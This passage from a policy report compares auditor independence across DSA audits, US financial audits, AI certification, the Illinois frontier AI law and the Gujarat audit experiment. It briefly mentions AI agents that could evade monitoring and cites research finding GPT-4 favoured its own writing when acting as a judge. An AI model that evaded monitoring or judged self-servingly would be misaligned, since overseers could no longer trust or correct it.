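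Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, reads the rule more narrowly. He argues that auditors may use a platform's metrics but must interpret the law themselves, because their task under Article 37 is to assess compliance with the DSA, not with the platform's understanding of it. EY's contract with Meta, Facebook's owner, barred the auditor from interpreting the law. The DSA requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post manifestly illegal content. Facebook took this to mean at least seven violations in a year, and blocked such users for 24 hours. Holznagel found no instance in the Facebook audit where EY substantively interpreted the law or called Meta's interpretation inadequate.

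Auditors who check only whether Facebook blocks users after the seventh violation can be accurate and still miss that seven may be too many. Holznagel's reading fits the purpose of an audit better, but it would make results less predictable, since two firms could read "frequently" differently. Holznagel accepts this and compares it to lower courts reaching different decisions. Auditors already interpret and test the same rule differently. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared the audits of eight platforms that influencers commonly use. Auditors found all eight compliant with a rule on labelling commercial posts, even though they understood the rule inconsistently and examined it with varying rigour.

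### Little testing of algorithms

Most of the first auditors relied on documents, interviews and inspections of single cases. For example, EY checked that Facebook acknowledges reports of illegal content by inspecting one submission and its automatic receipt. In its YouTube audit, EY examined documents and code for the recommender system, which chooses the videos people see, but declined to give any assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring" of the algorithms. KPMG and Deloitte made similar statements in other audits. Holznagel also found that auditors mostly checked how platforms had assessed the risks they posed to society, rather than whether the assessments were right.

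Documents can be wrong about what an algorithm does. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34% of the videos it showed to certain accounts, although those accounts had never commented on anything. An auditor who confirmed only that TikTok displays explanations would have missed this error.

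Solarova and colleagues studied the 2024 audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and found inconsistent methods and little technical depth. They want auditors to simulate users. To check whether a platform complies with the ban on showing minors advertising based on profiling, an auditor could create 200 accounts with a stated age of 15, have half of them watch football videos and the other half make-up videos, and compare the advertisements each group sees. A clear difference would suggest that the platform was using the accounts' behaviour to choose advertisements, though the auditor would first have to rule out advertisements chosen only to match the video on screen.

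Auditors can also become financially or structurally dependent on the platforms they audit, a risk called "audit capture". Inconsistent methods do not prove capture, because vague legal duties, a lack of technical skill or fear of being sued could lead a firm with no conflict of interest to write the same cautious reports.

### When the Commission is investigating

EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions for Facebook because the Commission was investigating the platform, and KPMG gave none on six for TikTok for the same reason. They reasoned that the Commission might hold significant evidence they had not seen. An industry group, the European Contact Group, had advised auditors to refrain from giving conclusions in many such cases. Its members include EY, Deloitte and KPMG, which carried out 17 of the first 19 audits.

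Article 37 allows auditors to explain that they could not reach an opinion. But EY reported that Facebook had cooperated fully, so the auditors apparently had the access they needed. Someone else may always hold contrary evidence, but reasonable assurance does not require certainty. Under the delegated regulation, outside signs of risk are a reason for more testing. An open investigation appears to be such a sign, so the rules seem to favour a closer audit over none.

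FTI Consulting issued negative conclusions on X's handling of risks to society while the Commission was investigating the same subject. FTI found, for instance, that X had not properly assessed how its recommender system affected those risks. X claimed to have separately assessed the risks from its use of data, but did not produce the assessment.

X declined to follow these recommendations, citing the investigation and uncertainty about the law. It then hired BDO, a member of the European Contact Group, and BDO withheld conclusions on the matters under investigation. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reports that only X and AliExpress changed auditors among the 19 services in both rounds. This does not prove that X was looking for a milder auditor, and FTI's harsher findings may partly reflect worse compliance at X. But the group's guidance made it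 predictable that BDO would withhold conclusions, and Article 37 does not prevent a platform from changing auditors to avoid such conclusions. The Article's specific conditions deal mainly with self-interest, self-review and familiarity, and offer little protection against intimidation.

### Financial audits and AI certification

US rules on financial audits deal more directly with replacing an auditor. When a listed company changes its auditor, it must disclose whether it dismissed the old one and describe any significant disagreements between them from about the past two years. The former auditor then states publicly whether it agrees with the company's description. If X had faced such a rule, readers of BDO's report would at least have had an official statement of the dispute with FTI.

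The main US independence rule is Rule 2-01 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Its general test is whether a reasonable investor who knew all relevant facts would think the auditor capable of impartial judgement. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, registers and inspects audit firms.

Bodies that certify management systems follow ISO/IEC 17021-1. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds requirements for those that certify AI management systems against ISO/IEC 42001, including what their auditors must know.

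| Subject | DSA audits | US financial audits | Certification of AI management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial ties | General ban on conflicts of interest | No direct investment in the client, however small | General duty to resist financial pressure |
| Advice to the client | No related services for 12 months before and after | A list of banned services, including designing financial systems subject to the audit | No consulting on management systems, for any client |
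| Waiting period for people | None specified in Article 37 | One year before an audit team member takes a senior financial reporting role at the client | Two years before a former consultant to the client can help audit it |
| Rotation | The firm, after 10 years | The lead partner, after five years | No fixed limit |
| Fees tied to results | Banned | Banned | Covered by the duty to resist financial pressure |
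| Who checks the auditor | The platform, before hiring | The PCAOB, every year for the largest firms and at least every three years for other firms that audit listed companies | Usually a national accreditation body |

The three regimes have different weak points. The US rules let a company keep the same audit firm for decades as long as the partner changes. Certification bodies are not allowed to sell advice on management systems, but they compete for clients who want a certificate. The DSA eventually requires a change of audit firm, but it has no equivalent of the PCAOB to examine the auditors' work. That gap is probably the most serious weakness for AI systems, because few readers of an audit report can judge the technical work themselves.

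### Outside and internal auditors compared

The table sets a bank's internal auditors beside two kinds of outside auditor.

| | Internal auditor at a bank | DSA auditor | US financial auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | The bank | An outside firm | An outside firm |
| Appointment | The board appoints the head of internal audit | The platform | The board's audit committee |
| Payment | A salary from the bank | A fee from the platform | A fee from the company |
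| Permitted advice | May advise, but should not audit an activity they were responsible for in the past 12 months | Recommendations in the audit, but no related services | Services that Rule 2-01 permits and the audit committee approves |
| Duty to report outside | Usually none, though examiners can read the work | None in Article 37; the platform sends the report to the authorities | Must report some illegal acts to the SEC if the board does not |
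| Liability | Mainly dismissal or professional discipline | Depends on the contract and national law | Lawsuits from investors, and sanctions from the SEC and PCAOB |
| Published result | Usually none | A report on each obligation, without confidential details | An opinion on the accounts |

All three depend on the audited organisation for money. Outside auditors differ from internal ones mainly in that they have other clients and sign a conclusion the public can read. A firm that gets 2% of its revenue from a platform can survive losing the contract, whereas an internal auditor who loses the job loses a whole salary. But the partner in charge of the audit may depend on that client for most of his or her income.

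Financial auditors face the greatest consequences for a bad audit. Liability gives auditors a reason to examine evidence more carefully, but it can also make them report less. This may be why auditors under the EU's Digital Services Act avoided matters under investigation.

### Which frontier developers must have an audit?

As of December 2026, Illinois is the only US state that has enacted a law requiring outside audits of frontier AI developers. The governor signed it on 6 July (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). The audits become an annual duty from 1 January 2028, according to a summary by the technology distributor Carahsoft, so no developer has yet had to undergo one.

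The auditor will check whether a large developer complies with its own published safety framework and must have no financial interest in the developer. The developer has to publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days and send them to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation of the law and $3 million for each later one.

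As with the DSA, the audited company partly writes the criteria for its own audit. Suppose one developer promises to test whether every new model can help with biological weapons but tests only nine out of ten, while another promises to "consider appropriate testing" and tests none. An audit that checks only whether developers follow their frameworks could fail the first and pass the second. State law limits how weak a framework can be by requiring it to cover certain subjects.

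California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act use the same basic model as the Illinois law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), but they do not require an outside audit, so they have no need to define an independent auditor. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change in Illinois as a move from disclosure to independent verification.

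The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "independent external evaluators" to test the riskiest models. It makes exceptions, for example when a developer has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. This duty covers testing the model rather than auditing the company, and the code has no waiting periods or rotation limits like those in Article 37.

The DSA may lead to an audit of a frontier developer's product before Illinois law does. A newly designated service's first audit covers a period that starts four months after the Commission's notice, and the auditors must complete their report within a year of that start. If the Commission notified OpenAI in August 2026, the period for ChatGPT begins in December 2026 and the report is due by December 2027. The audit will cover duties such as protecting minors and limiting illegal content, but not whether OpenAI's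 internal agents could evade monitoring.

No federal law requires frontier audits, and supporters of such a law disagree about whether evaluators should need a licence. In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that the draft would not require evaluators to have a licence and that safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

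The case for licensing auditors is that a developer should not be the only judge of whether its auditor is competent and independent. Brundage and colleagues propose a tiered accreditation programme and a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, that could revoke accreditation. They also call for disclosure of auditors' financial relationships, standard contract terms that stop developers from shopping for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and audit firms.

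The case against licensing evaluators is that few people can test frontier models well, and a slow or expensive licence could exclude small non-profits while admitting large accounting firms with less technical skill. A licensing body would also need agreed standards for good work, which the field mostly lacks. A reasonable compromise would be for the body to register qualified evaluators quickly, inspect samples of their work and remove those who do it badly. Its inspectors could then learn from real audits before writing a detailed entrance test.

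### An auditor who helped design the client's tests

Suppose a chatbot company pays an evaluation firm €200,000 to design a method for measuring how often the chatbot gives children dangerous dieting advice. The company uses the method for its monthly tests, then asks the same firm to carry out its DSA audit, which will cover the protection of minors.

When a firm audits a method it designed, the main threat to its independence is self-review. If the firm forgot to include conversations in Spanish when it designed the method, it may well forget to ask about them in the audit. Suppose one method in four has a serious gap, and that a new auditor would notice it 60% of the time but the designer only 20%. A serious gap would then go unnoticed in 10% of audits by a new auditor and 20% of audits by the designer. The designer also has a reputation to protect, so it may play down a gap it does notice.

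The DSA rules exclude the firm if it finished the design nine months before the audit began. The Commission counts advice on internal controls, or even a single test for the company's own use, as a related service, regardless of the fee.

If the firm finished its work 14 months before the audit, it would pass the 12-month test. But if the company were still using the method, the firm would be auditing its own work. Article 37's general ban on conflicts of interest should still exclude the firm, because the 12-month rule is only one example of what that ban covers. A more suitable waiting period would begin when the company stopped using the method.

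The other regimes would treat the firm differently. If the method were part of an AI management system, a certification body could not have designed it, and a consultant who had would have to wait two years before helping to audit the client. The closest comparison under the SEC's Rule 2-01 is a firm that designs a financial system and then audits the figures it produces, which the rule generally forbids. A ban on financial interests, like the one in Illinois, would not by itself exclude the firm, because a fixed fee already paid gives it no stake in the client's future. New York City's bias audit rules exclude people who helped develop the hiring tool, which may not cover someone who designed only the test.

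Auditors also influence their clients' methods even when they don't sell them advice. A DSA auditor that reaches a negative conclusion must recommend specific measures, and a year later it may have to judge whether those measures worked. The risk to independence is smaller if the auditor recommends a result, such as "measure errors separately in each language", and leaves the company to design the test. If the auditor specifies the questions, the sample and the pass mark, it has done much the same work as a consultant.

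An evaluator might also publish a free set of test questions that many developers adopt. The usual bans on paid advice would not apply, because no client paid for the questions, but the evaluator could still be reluctant to find fault with them. Excluding every such evaluator would remove some of the most capable people from a small field. The company could instead hire a second firm to examine only the choice of questions and the gaps in them, and let the evaluator audit the rest. That would not work for the firm that took the €200,000, because the DSA requires every firm in a joint audit to be independent.

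## Who chooses and pays the auditor

If the chatbot company hires an audit firm that has never worked for it, the firm will probably meet the DSA's independence conditions. But the company chooses the firm, pays it, and can pick another one next year. Most outside audits of algorithms work this way, according to *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*. The paper grades auditors by who controls them. Self-review gets the lowest grade, followed by review by a second team under the same managers, and then by a separate organisation that the audited firm pays. In the top grade, someone other than the audited firm appoints and pays the auditor, and the auditor has enforceable rights of access.

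Critics of client-paid audits argue roughly as follows:

1. The client chooses and pays the auditor.
2. The auditor wants the client's business again.
3. Other people cannot easily tell when a finding is too lenient.
4. Therefore, findings lean towards the client.

The argument also assumes that the client wants a lenient finding, which is not always true. A flattering report is no use to a bank that wants to know whether its credit model works. The best evidence on these questions comes from audits of pollution, factory conditions and company accounts rather than audits of AI.

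The first premise holds in most markets, but clothing brands, for example, often pay for audits of their suppliers' factories. *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (DeFond and Lennox, 2015) cites evidence for the second premise from research on financial audits, in which auditors who criticised a client's internal controls were more likely to lose the client. The third premise is harder to test because researchers need to know the truth as well as what the auditor reported, but an experiment in India provided both.

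### The Gujarat experiment

The Indian state of Gujarat requires industrial plants that could pollute heavily to have an outside audit every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the plant's air and water emissions, and reports to the plant and the state's pollution board. Plants normally hire and pay the auditors themselves. They paid about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

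Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to test a different system in 2009 and 2010. They took 473 plants and put about half of them, at random, under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random from the certified firms that had volunteered.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees.
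- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings. These "back-checks" typically took place ten days after the audit visit.
- In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other plants kept the old system. Late in the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at a sample of these plants, without warning the auditors that this might happen. The table shows the approximate shares of readings within the legal limit, calculated from the study's estimates.

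| | Plant chose and paid the auditor | New system |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| According to the back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

The new system therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Under the old system, auditors tended to report figures just below the limit. For airborne particles, 73% of their readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings. Under the new system, 39% of the auditors' readings fell in that range, compared with 14% of the engineers', so some false reporting continued.

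In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems, and they reported more pollution at the plants the researchers had assigned to them than at the plants they audited under the old system. Better auditors joining the new system therefore cannot explain the whole change.

About six months after the last audits, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. For one common measure of water pollution, that would be a fall of about 43 milligrams per litre, compared with a limit of 30. Most of the fall came from water pollutants and from the dirtiest plants. The board kept its harshest penalties for extreme pollution, so those plants had the most to fear from accurate reports. The share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The size of the fall is also uncertain, since it drops to 0.11 standard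 deviations if the highest 1% of readings are capped.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300. They measured two years of results and warned that the effect might fade if back-checkers began to collude with auditors.

### Which part of the package worked?

The experiment tested the four changes together because there were too few plants to test them separately, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. However, the timing of the results gives some clues.

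Auditors under the new system reported more pollution from the start of the first year, before they could earn a bonus for accuracy, so random assignment, central payment and back-checks must have had some effect on their own. When the bonus began, reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to plants under the old system. This suggests the bonus helped too, although something else could have changed at the same time.

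There is also some evidence that the back-checks helped. Late in the experiment, auditors who had recently been back-checked at an old-system plant became more accurate at such plants, probably because they had realised that engineers could turn up there too.

The higher fee alone probably would not have worked. An auditor could have kept the extra money and gone on inventing readings, or passed some of it to the plant. Back-checks alone might also have done little, because plants could still have chosen the most lenient auditor. Random assignment removed that choice, but without back-checks an auditor could still have accepted a bribe.

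Random assignment did not remove every financial tie either. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found in *What Does Reputation Buy?* (2013) that many auditors also worked as environmental consultants. Plants under the old system that hired a consultant paid about 34,000 rupees on average, more than they paid for an audit. The reform reduced false reports even though plants under the new system could still choose their own consultants, so an auditor might have hoped to win such work by being lenient.

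### When a factory pays for its own audit

In global supply chains, who pays for the audit varies from one audit to the next. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) examined 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all conducted by one large audit company between 2004 and 2009. The auditors looked for violations such as child labour, locked exits and unpaid wages. The study compared audits of the same factory over time, which removes the effect of lasting differences between factories.

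Auditors reported 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid for the audit than when the brand buying the factory's goods paid, an average of 5.9 instead of 6.5. They reported 4% fewer, or about 6.2, when the audit team included someone who had audited the factory before.

These effects are much smaller than the one in Gujarat, but the two studies measured different things. Short and colleagues had no back-checks, so they could not tell how many violations the auditors missed under either arrangement. They also did not assign the payer at random. The audit company told them that brands nearly always decided who would pay and that a factory's record did not drive the decision. But some other difference between the audits could still explain part of the gap.

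A buyer may not want an audit to find problems either, for example when it has a large order due next month. *Ethical Audits and the Supply Chains of Global Corporations*, a policy brief based on interviews, describes deception in these audits as widespread and known to the corporations that rely on them.

### Does inspecting the auditors help?

A regulator can also inspect auditors' work while letting clients choose and pay their auditors, as the PCAOB does for auditors of companies listed in the United States. Several studies suggest that its inspections improved audits.

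*Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared auditors in foreign countries whose governments do not allow PCAOB inspections with auditors elsewhere. There was no observable difference between the two groups before inspections began. Afterwards, Lamoreaux found higher audit quality among the auditors the PCAOB could inspect, including in countries that already had a local audit regulator.

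DeFond and Lennox compared how audit firms with different inspection results changed over time. When inspectors found more deficiencies in a firm's audits of internal controls, the firm later issued more adverse opinions on its clients' controls. This is the opposite of what auditors would do if they cared only about keeping clients.

In *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, Gipper, Leuz and Maffett used differences in when the inspection regime reached each company to study its effects. They found that investors reacted more strongly to a company's earnings news after the regime reached that company. This is evidence that investors trusted the figures more, but not direct evidence that the figures were more accurate.

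Inspections can also make auditors too cautious. *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Accuracy of Accounting Estimates?* examined the money that banks set aside for loans they do not expect to recover. After inspectors criticised more audits of these estimates, the estimates became more cautious and less accurate. Private companies, whose audits the PCAOB does not inspect, showed no such change. An auditor who fears criticism for passing a bad credit model might similarly fail a good one, and an inspector who looks only for missed faults would not notice.

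Auditors may also work harder only where they expect an inspection. *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort*, by Aobdia and Petacchi, studies the checks that large audit firms run on their own work. Audit teams could often predict which audits the firm would check, and they concentrated their effort on those. The Gujarat auditors, by contrast, knew how likely a back-check was but not when or where it would happen.

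*The Unintended Consequences of the Frequency of PCAOB Inspection* reports that, outside the four largest audit firms, clients of auditors inspected annually may get better audits than clients of those inspected every three years, but may also pay significantly higher fees.

### Skilled person reviews in the United Kingdom

UK financial regulators have a power closer to the Gujarat system. Under section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how financial firms treat customers and markets, can order a review of a firm by an outside expert. The expert, known in law as a "skilled person", may be an accountant, lawyer, actuary or someone with technical skills.

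The FCA decides what the review will cover, and the firm pays. The FCA's *Skilled person reviews* describes two ways to appoint the expert:

| | The firm appoints | The FCA appoints |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | The firm proposes an expert for the FCA's approval, or the FCA nominates one or offers a shortlist | The FCA chooses, sometimes after a tender |
| Contract | With the firm | With the FCA |
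| Payment | By the firm | By the firm |
| Report | To the FCA through the firm, which can normally comment first | Directly to the FCA |
| Reviews in 2025/26 | 26 | 5 |

The report is for the FCA in both cases. Even when the firm appoints the expert, the FCA can talk to the expert during the work and discuss the final report without the firm present.

Before approving an expert, the FCA considers the expert's skills, any conflicts of interest and whether the expert is detached enough to be objective. Under *SUP 5.4 Appointment and reporting process*, a section of the FCA's handbook, someone who helped develop an information system may not be suitable to judge it. The FCA may still approve a firm's existing auditor or adviser where this saves money.

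The 19 reviews that finished in 2025/26 cost an average of £2.5 million each, according to the FCA. That may be reasonable for a firm that has already caused concern, but it would be a lot to pay for an annual check on one credit model.

The published figures do not show whether any review examined AI, because they have no category for AI or models. Only one of the 31 reviews came under technology and information management. But the 12 reviews of financial crime and the eight of controls and risk management could have covered models, such as one that flags suspicious payments.

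The figures also don't show whether experts appointed by the FCA are stricter than those chosen by firms. Simply comparing the two groups would not settle this, because the FCA may appoint the expert itself in the most serious cases. To find out, the FCA would need to decide at random who appoints the expert in similar cases, or have someone repeat part of the work from both groups.

### Reputation, liability and expertise

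Defenders of client-paid audits can reply that a lenient auditor will lose its good reputation. Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors' reputations depend almost entirely on the quality and integrity of their work, but they also want safeguards, such as banning lead auditors from holding shares in the AI company they audit.

Reputation had some effect in Gujarat. Duflo and colleagues measured the accuracy of 17 audit firms that plants had chosen. Fifteen appeared to understate pollution, seven of them by a statistically significant amount, but a few were about right. A firm at the 75th percentile for accuracy received about 12% more per audit than one at the 25th, though with only 17 firms this could be chance. Clients of the more accurate firms also faced fewer costly penalties. The likely explanation is that cleaner plants hired accurate auditors to show the board that they had nothing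 to hide.

A market can support some honest auditors even if most others are lenient. An auditor can also have one reputation among regulators for accuracy and another among clients for leniency. If clients choose the auditor, the reputation for leniency may bring in more work, and bad publicity may not change that. In research described by CFO, a magazine for finance executives, Clive Lennox and Jeffrey Pittman examined 483 PCAOB inspection reports and found that negative reports did not reduce an audit firm's market share.

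Liability is a stronger reply in principle, but a penalty deters an auditor only if someone is likely to discover the leniency. Gujarat's rules already allowed the board to strike off auditors who filed false reports. Suppose a lenient finding protects a contract worth €100,000. If 1% of lenient findings are discovered, the penalty must exceed €10 million to make leniency unprofitable on average. If a regulator rechecks one audit in five and a recheck exposes leniency half the time, a penalty of just over €1 million is enough. Liability and rechecks therefore work better together than either does alone.

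The most serious objection to random assignment is the loss of expertise, since a client may choose an auditor who understands its systems. Short and colleagues found that each extra training course taken by a team's best-trained member was associated with about 0.14 more reported violations. On those figures, having a brand pay for the audit instead of the factory would raise reported violations by about 0.6 per audit, but switching to a team whose best-trained member had taken five fewer courses would lower them by about 0.7.

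A regulator can avoid much of this loss by choosing at random from only qualified auditors, as the Gujarat researchers did. It can also assign each auditor for several years, which Duflo and colleagues suggest for complex work such as financial audits. Random assignment could work even with few auditors. If only three firms can audit a frontier AI developer, each has a one-in-three chance of the next assignment, and a lenient report does not improve that chance. But a developer would have good reason to object if one of the three also advised a competitor.

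### Evidence from AI audits

No published study appears to have tested whether the accuracy of AI audits depends on who chose or paid the auditor. The closest evidence is a few individual cases. In one, X replaced a Digital Services Act auditor that had criticized it with one that withheld conclusions on the disputed subjects. The critics would expect this, but a single case cannot show how common it is.

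Professional Paraplanner's *FCA announces second cohort for AI live testing* (2026) reports that the UK's FCA is working with Advai, an outside company that specialises in AI assurance, to test AI applications from eight financial firms, including Barclays and Lloyds Banking Group. The FCA's choice of Advai shows that a regulator can select the tester. However, the firms applied to join a scheme meant to help them, so they have less reason to hide problems than a polluting plant did.

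The Gujarat system would be easier to copy for some AI audits than for others. Two engineers who measure the same chimney a few days apart should get similar readings. A second auditor could likewise recalculate a credit model's default rates from the same loan records. But if the first auditor judged a platform's assessment of risks to children "adequate", a second might honestly disagree, and paying auditors a bonus for agreeing could lead them to guess each other's opinions.

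Paying the auditor independently also does not help if the auditor and the client rely on the same tools. *Who Audits Whom* cites research in which GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, favoured its own kind of writing when acting as a judge. If an auditor chosen by a regulator used the same language model as the client's agent, both might miss the same problems.

New York City's audits of hiring tools would suit a first experiment because they compare selection rates between groups, which a second auditor could recalculate from the same data. The city could assign auditors to half of the employers at random, let the other half choose their own, and have someone recheck a sample of audits from both groups. The DSA covers too few platforms for such a trial to give a clear result, but the Commission could still repeat some of the auditors' tests without warning.

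## When regulators rely on reviews by others

The European Commission could repeat a few of a DSA auditor's tests, but it could hardly repeat every audit in full. Most reviewers have the same problem, so they use other people's checks in place of some of their own. This is called reliance, and it often forms a chain. At a bank, validators test the models, internal auditors check a sample of the validations, and examiners check a sample of the internal auditors' work.

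Suppose the validators reviewed 40 models last year and did two of the reviews badly. Internal auditors who pick eight of the 40 at random have a 36% chance of including at least one bad review. If examiners then pick two of those eight files at random, they have only a 10% chance of seeing one. The examiners learn little about the 40 models from two files, but they can see whether the internal auditors notice faults and follow them up. If the auditors do, the examiners have some reason to trust their work on the other six files, but nobody has checked the validators' reviews of the remaining 32 models.

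Adding reviewers to a chain helps only if each one looks at some of the evidence. If three reviewers would each miss a certain fault half the time, and they look for it independently, all three will miss it 12.5% of the time. If the second and third only confirm that the first one signed, the fault will go unnoticed 50% of the time.

### Using internal audit's work

Under International Standard on Auditing 610, outside auditors of company accounts may use internal audit's work only if the internal auditors are objective enough, competent, and systematic. Even then, the outside auditors must do more of the work themselves where the risk of error is higher or the subject needs more judgement. They also repeat some of what the internal auditors did, and they remain solely responsible for their opinion.

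The US equivalent, the PCAOB's standard AS 2605, describes two ways to test internal auditors' work. If the internal auditors traced 60 loans back to payment records, the outside auditor could retrace ten of them to check that the results were recorded correctly, or trace ten other loans to check whether the internal auditors had chosen easy ones. The standard gives the existence of cash as a typical low-risk subject and values that depend on significant estimates as a typical high-risk one. A credit model used in the bank's estimate of future loan losses falls in the high-risk category, so the outside auditor has to test it directly.

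Bank examiners follow a similar procedure. Under the 2003 edition of the *Internal and External Audits* booklet in the Comptroller's Handbook, OCC examiners read a sample of internal audit's working papers in every supervisory cycle to decide how far to rely on internal audit. The sample should cover a cross-section of the bank, preferably with papers from high-risk areas, technology audits and activities new to the bank. An audit of a bank's first AI agent would fit all three descriptions. Examiners also compare the bank's list of unresolved findings with the original audit reports, in case some findings are missing from the list.

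If a bank's internal audit does not meet the legal standard, examiners should consider citing a violation. They therefore have stronger grounds for criticising a weak audit of a model than a thin validation file.

### Which AI systems their makers may assess

The EU AI Act relies on makers to do much of the first check. It treats two groups of systems as high-risk. The first is systems for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, marking exams and credit scoring. The second is AI that is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, where the law requires an outside assessment.

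The table combines the procedures as first adopted, given in the European Commission's *Article 43*, with the amendments of July 2026. A harmonised standard is a technical standard that the EU has recognised as a way to show compliance with a law. Common specifications are rules the Commission can adopt where such standards are missing.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
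| Biometrics, such as face recognition, if the maker has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications | The maker, or a notified body if the maker prefers |
| Other biometrics | A notified body |
| Biometrics for police, immigration or asylum authorities, where the notified-body procedure applies | A market surveillance authority, acting as the notified body |
| Other listed uses, including credit scoring, recruitment and education | The maker |
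| Products such as medical devices and toys | Whoever the product law names, often a notified body, which also checks the AI Act's requirements |
| Machinery | Whoever the machinery law names, under AI requirements that the Commission must add to that law |

A bank that builds its own credit model will therefore assess it without a notified body. The Disease X program would probably need one, because EU device law requires outside assessment of most diagnostic software. As with DSA audits, the maker chooses and pays the notified body.

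Makers that assess their own systems have three tasks:

1. They check that their quality management system meets the Act's requirements.
2. They examine the technical file to see whether the AI system meets the requirements on matters such as data, accuracy and human oversight.
3. They confirm that the design process and the plan for monitoring after sale match the file.

The maker then signs a declaration of conformity, applies the CE mark and, for most listed uses, registers the system in an EU database. The Act does not require the assessors to be independent of the system's developers, so a bank could have either its validators or the developers themselves do the assessment.

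A maker can also decide that its system is not high-risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The maker must write down its reasons and register the system, and national authorities can ask to see them. This exemption doesn't cover credit models, because they profile people.

### What the technical file contains

The technical file has to cover:

- the system's purpose, versions, hardware and instructions for users
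- the design choices, including the model's structure and what the developers optimised it for
- where the training data came from, and how people selected, labelled and cleaned them
- the tests and their results, with dated and signed reports
- accuracy overall and for particular groups, known limitations, and foreseeable risks
- measures for human oversight and cybersecurity
- the risk management system, and changes to the AI system over its lifetime
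- the standards the maker applied, the declaration of conformity and the monitoring plan

Small firms may use a simplified version that notified bodies must accept. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the July amendments extended this to "small mid-cap" companies, which have fewer than 750 employees and either turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. A short file doesn't necessarily mean a small risk, since a 20-person company can make a diagnostic program that reads a million scans a year.

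Besides reading the file, a notified body can examine the training and test data, ask for further tests, and run its own if the maker's are not good enough. As a last resort, it can ask for access to the model, including its parameters. These powers also apply when the body assesses AI in a medical device.

Market surveillance authorities, the public bodies that police products after they go on sale, can demand the file, the data sets and the system's logs. They can also obtain the source code if they need it to judge compliance and other methods have failed. They can order the maker to fix, withdraw or recall a system. For a bank's credit model, the authority is normally the financial supervisor. The maker must keep the file for ten years, so a supervisor that doubts a credit model in 2031 could still compare the bank's original assessment with the defaults that followed.

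The supervisor may be the first outsider to read the bank's file. Self-assessment works better if makers think an outsider is likely to read their files. If an authority reads one file in 200 each year, a maker has less than a 5% chance of an inspection over ten years.

### The new dates

Makers of high-risk systems originally had to comply by August 2026 or August 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market and intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

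If a maker has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. A diagnostic program that goes on sale in July 2028 could still be sold in 2035 without an assessment under the AI Act, although device law would still apply. The rule gives makers a reason to launch early and avoid large updates, including some that would make the system safer.

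The delay happened mainly because the harmonised standards were not ready. According to the law firm Cooley, companies would have had to show compliance without finished benchmarks. If harmonised standards and common specifications are both still missing in December 2027, makers of biometric systems will not be allowed to assess their own systems and will all need a notified body to do it.

Those bodies may be scarce too. The European Union acknowledged in July that member states were late setting up the national arrangements for conformity assessment. Bodies already designated under product laws can assess high-risk AI under certain conditions for 18 months from 27 July 2026. That period ends in January 2028, and from then on a body that wants to assess AI in medical devices will presumably need a designation under the AI Act. The duties for products begin about six months later.

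The amendments make designation easier by allowing a single application under both the AI Act and a product law, where the product law provides for one. They also introduce codes for the kinds of product, biometric system and AI technology that each body is competent to assess. A body with long experience of heart monitors may know little about language models, and the codes should show this to authorities and customers.

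### Should medical devices leave the AI Act?

The AI Act's requirements apply directly to products in Section A of Annex I, which includes medical devices. For products in Section B, such as aircraft, the Commission has to build similar requirements into the separate laws that cover them.

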